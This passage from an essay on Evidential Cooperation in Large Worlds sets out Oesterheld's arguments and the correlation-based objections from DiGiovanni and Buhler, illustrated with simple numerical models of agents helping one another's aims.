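Under the Nash solution, agents 1 and 2 each spend 80% of their resources on the other's aims and 20% on agent 3's. Agent 3 splits its resources between the aims of agents 1 and 2. Agents 1 and 2 get 9 each and agent 3 gets 4. Agents 1 and 2 would get 10 each if they left agent 3 out, but they have a reason to include it because, as Oesterheld warns, leaving out a weak partner is evidence that stronger agents elsewhere will leave them out.

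### The causal decision theorist's refusal

A causal decision theorist rejects the scheme, because agent 1 gets 6 more units of X by producing X itself, whatever happens in region 2. This objection is stronger here than in the High-Low game, where it applied only to the players' reasoning. Here it also applies to the agents' acts, because when agents 1 and 2 help each other, each could have done better by not helping.

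One reply, the Evidentialist's Wager, is that someone who gives even a little credence to evidential decision theory (EDT) may have reason to follow it in a large universe. Oesterheld offers another reply that requires no credence in EDT. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, so an agent keeps acquiring near-copies. An agent who commits now to cooperating causes all its later copies to cooperate with one another. This gives a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate with its own future branches, but not with strangers in regions it can't affect.

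### What if nobody knows what distant agents want?

Someone who accepts EDT may still have no idea whom to help. Suppose agent 1 correctly guesses what agent 2 values with probability *g*, and agent 2 guesses agent 1's values equally well. A wrong guess produces nothing of value. Even if the agents are certain to make corresponding choices, helping is worth only 10*g*, so *g* must exceed 60%. If their choices correspond with probability 0.9, *g* must exceed 75%.

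Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth have many different values, so it would be odd to assume that ours are the most widespread. An inexact guess about other agents' values can also be useful if values vary gradually across the universe, because a civilisation that slightly misjudges one agent's aim may still benefit another whose aim is similar. But if values form small, widely separated clusters, a slightly wrong guess may benefit nobody.

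Some policies also require little knowledge of distant values. Civilisations could focus on preventing outcomes that most agents would dislike, such as great suffering, or leave the decision to better-informed successors. One of Oesterheld's suggestions is to make sure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, since they may be much better at working out what distant agents want.

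### Do agents who reason alike also want the same things?

ECL needs agents to be correlated with others whose aims differ from theirs. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a key reason to doubt that ECL should change what humans or early AI systems do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do.

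The calculation for a large universe shows why this matters. Suppose each agent with your aim reasons as you do with probability *s*, and each agent with the other aim does so with probability *d*. Helping is better when

10*dM* > 6(1 + *sM*).

If *M* is very large, *d* has to be more than 60% of *s* for helping to be worthwhile. If *s* is 10% and *d* is 1%, you should serve your own aim, because helping is mainly evidence that agents who share your aim are also giving it up.

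A large enough benefit can still make it worthwhile to help agents with different aims. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering has already reduced it to a very low level. The agent can gain one more unit for its own aim or produce 100 units for others. If agents elsewhere face the same choice, this agent should help unless it is at least 100 times as strongly correlated with agents who share its aim as with those who don't.

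Oesterheld expects *d* to be reasonably high because decision theories can serve almost any aim. A music lover and a mathematician can both follow the argument for ECL, since no step in it depends on what they want, but they might still respond to it differently.

Jim Buhler made a case similar to DiGiovanni's in a 2023 forum post, which may not reflect his current views. He argued that two agents' choices are correlated only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even one person may not meet these conditions on different days. For example, Alice may draw different conclusions from the same fact depending on who tells her or what mood she is in.

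Buhler compares correlated agents to animals that look and behave exactly alike. Such animals probably have a common origin, and he thinks the same is true of agents whose decisions are correlated. He therefore expects the agents correlated with Alice either to roughly share her values or to have values she can hardly predict. If she tries to help agents with different values, she is more likely to waste her resources than to gain from it. So although Buhler accepts ECL in theory, he thinks Alice should act as she would have without it.

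Buhler's conclusion doesn't follow from fragile correlations alone. If Alice is only weakly correlated even with herself on another day, she may also be only weakly correlated with distant agents who share her values. That would lower both *s* and *d*, and in a very large universe only their ratio matters. The comparison with animals supports the conclusion better, because it suggests that *d* is much lower than *s*. But Buhler allows that the gains might still be large if there are enough correlated agents.

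If DiGiovanni is right, agents who share an impartial value have less reason to serve other aims and more reason to expect similar choices from each other. Suppose Whiff thinks that 10% of agents in general reason exactly as it does, that 30% of those who share its value do, and that agents who reason differently push 30% of the time. Under EDT, Whiff should not push if it knows nothing about Poof's values, but should push once it learns that Poof shares its value, even if the outcomes are worth the same to Whiff in both cases.

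However, DiGiovanni claims only that agents are more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. The first correlation could be ten times as strong as the second and still be too weak to rely on.
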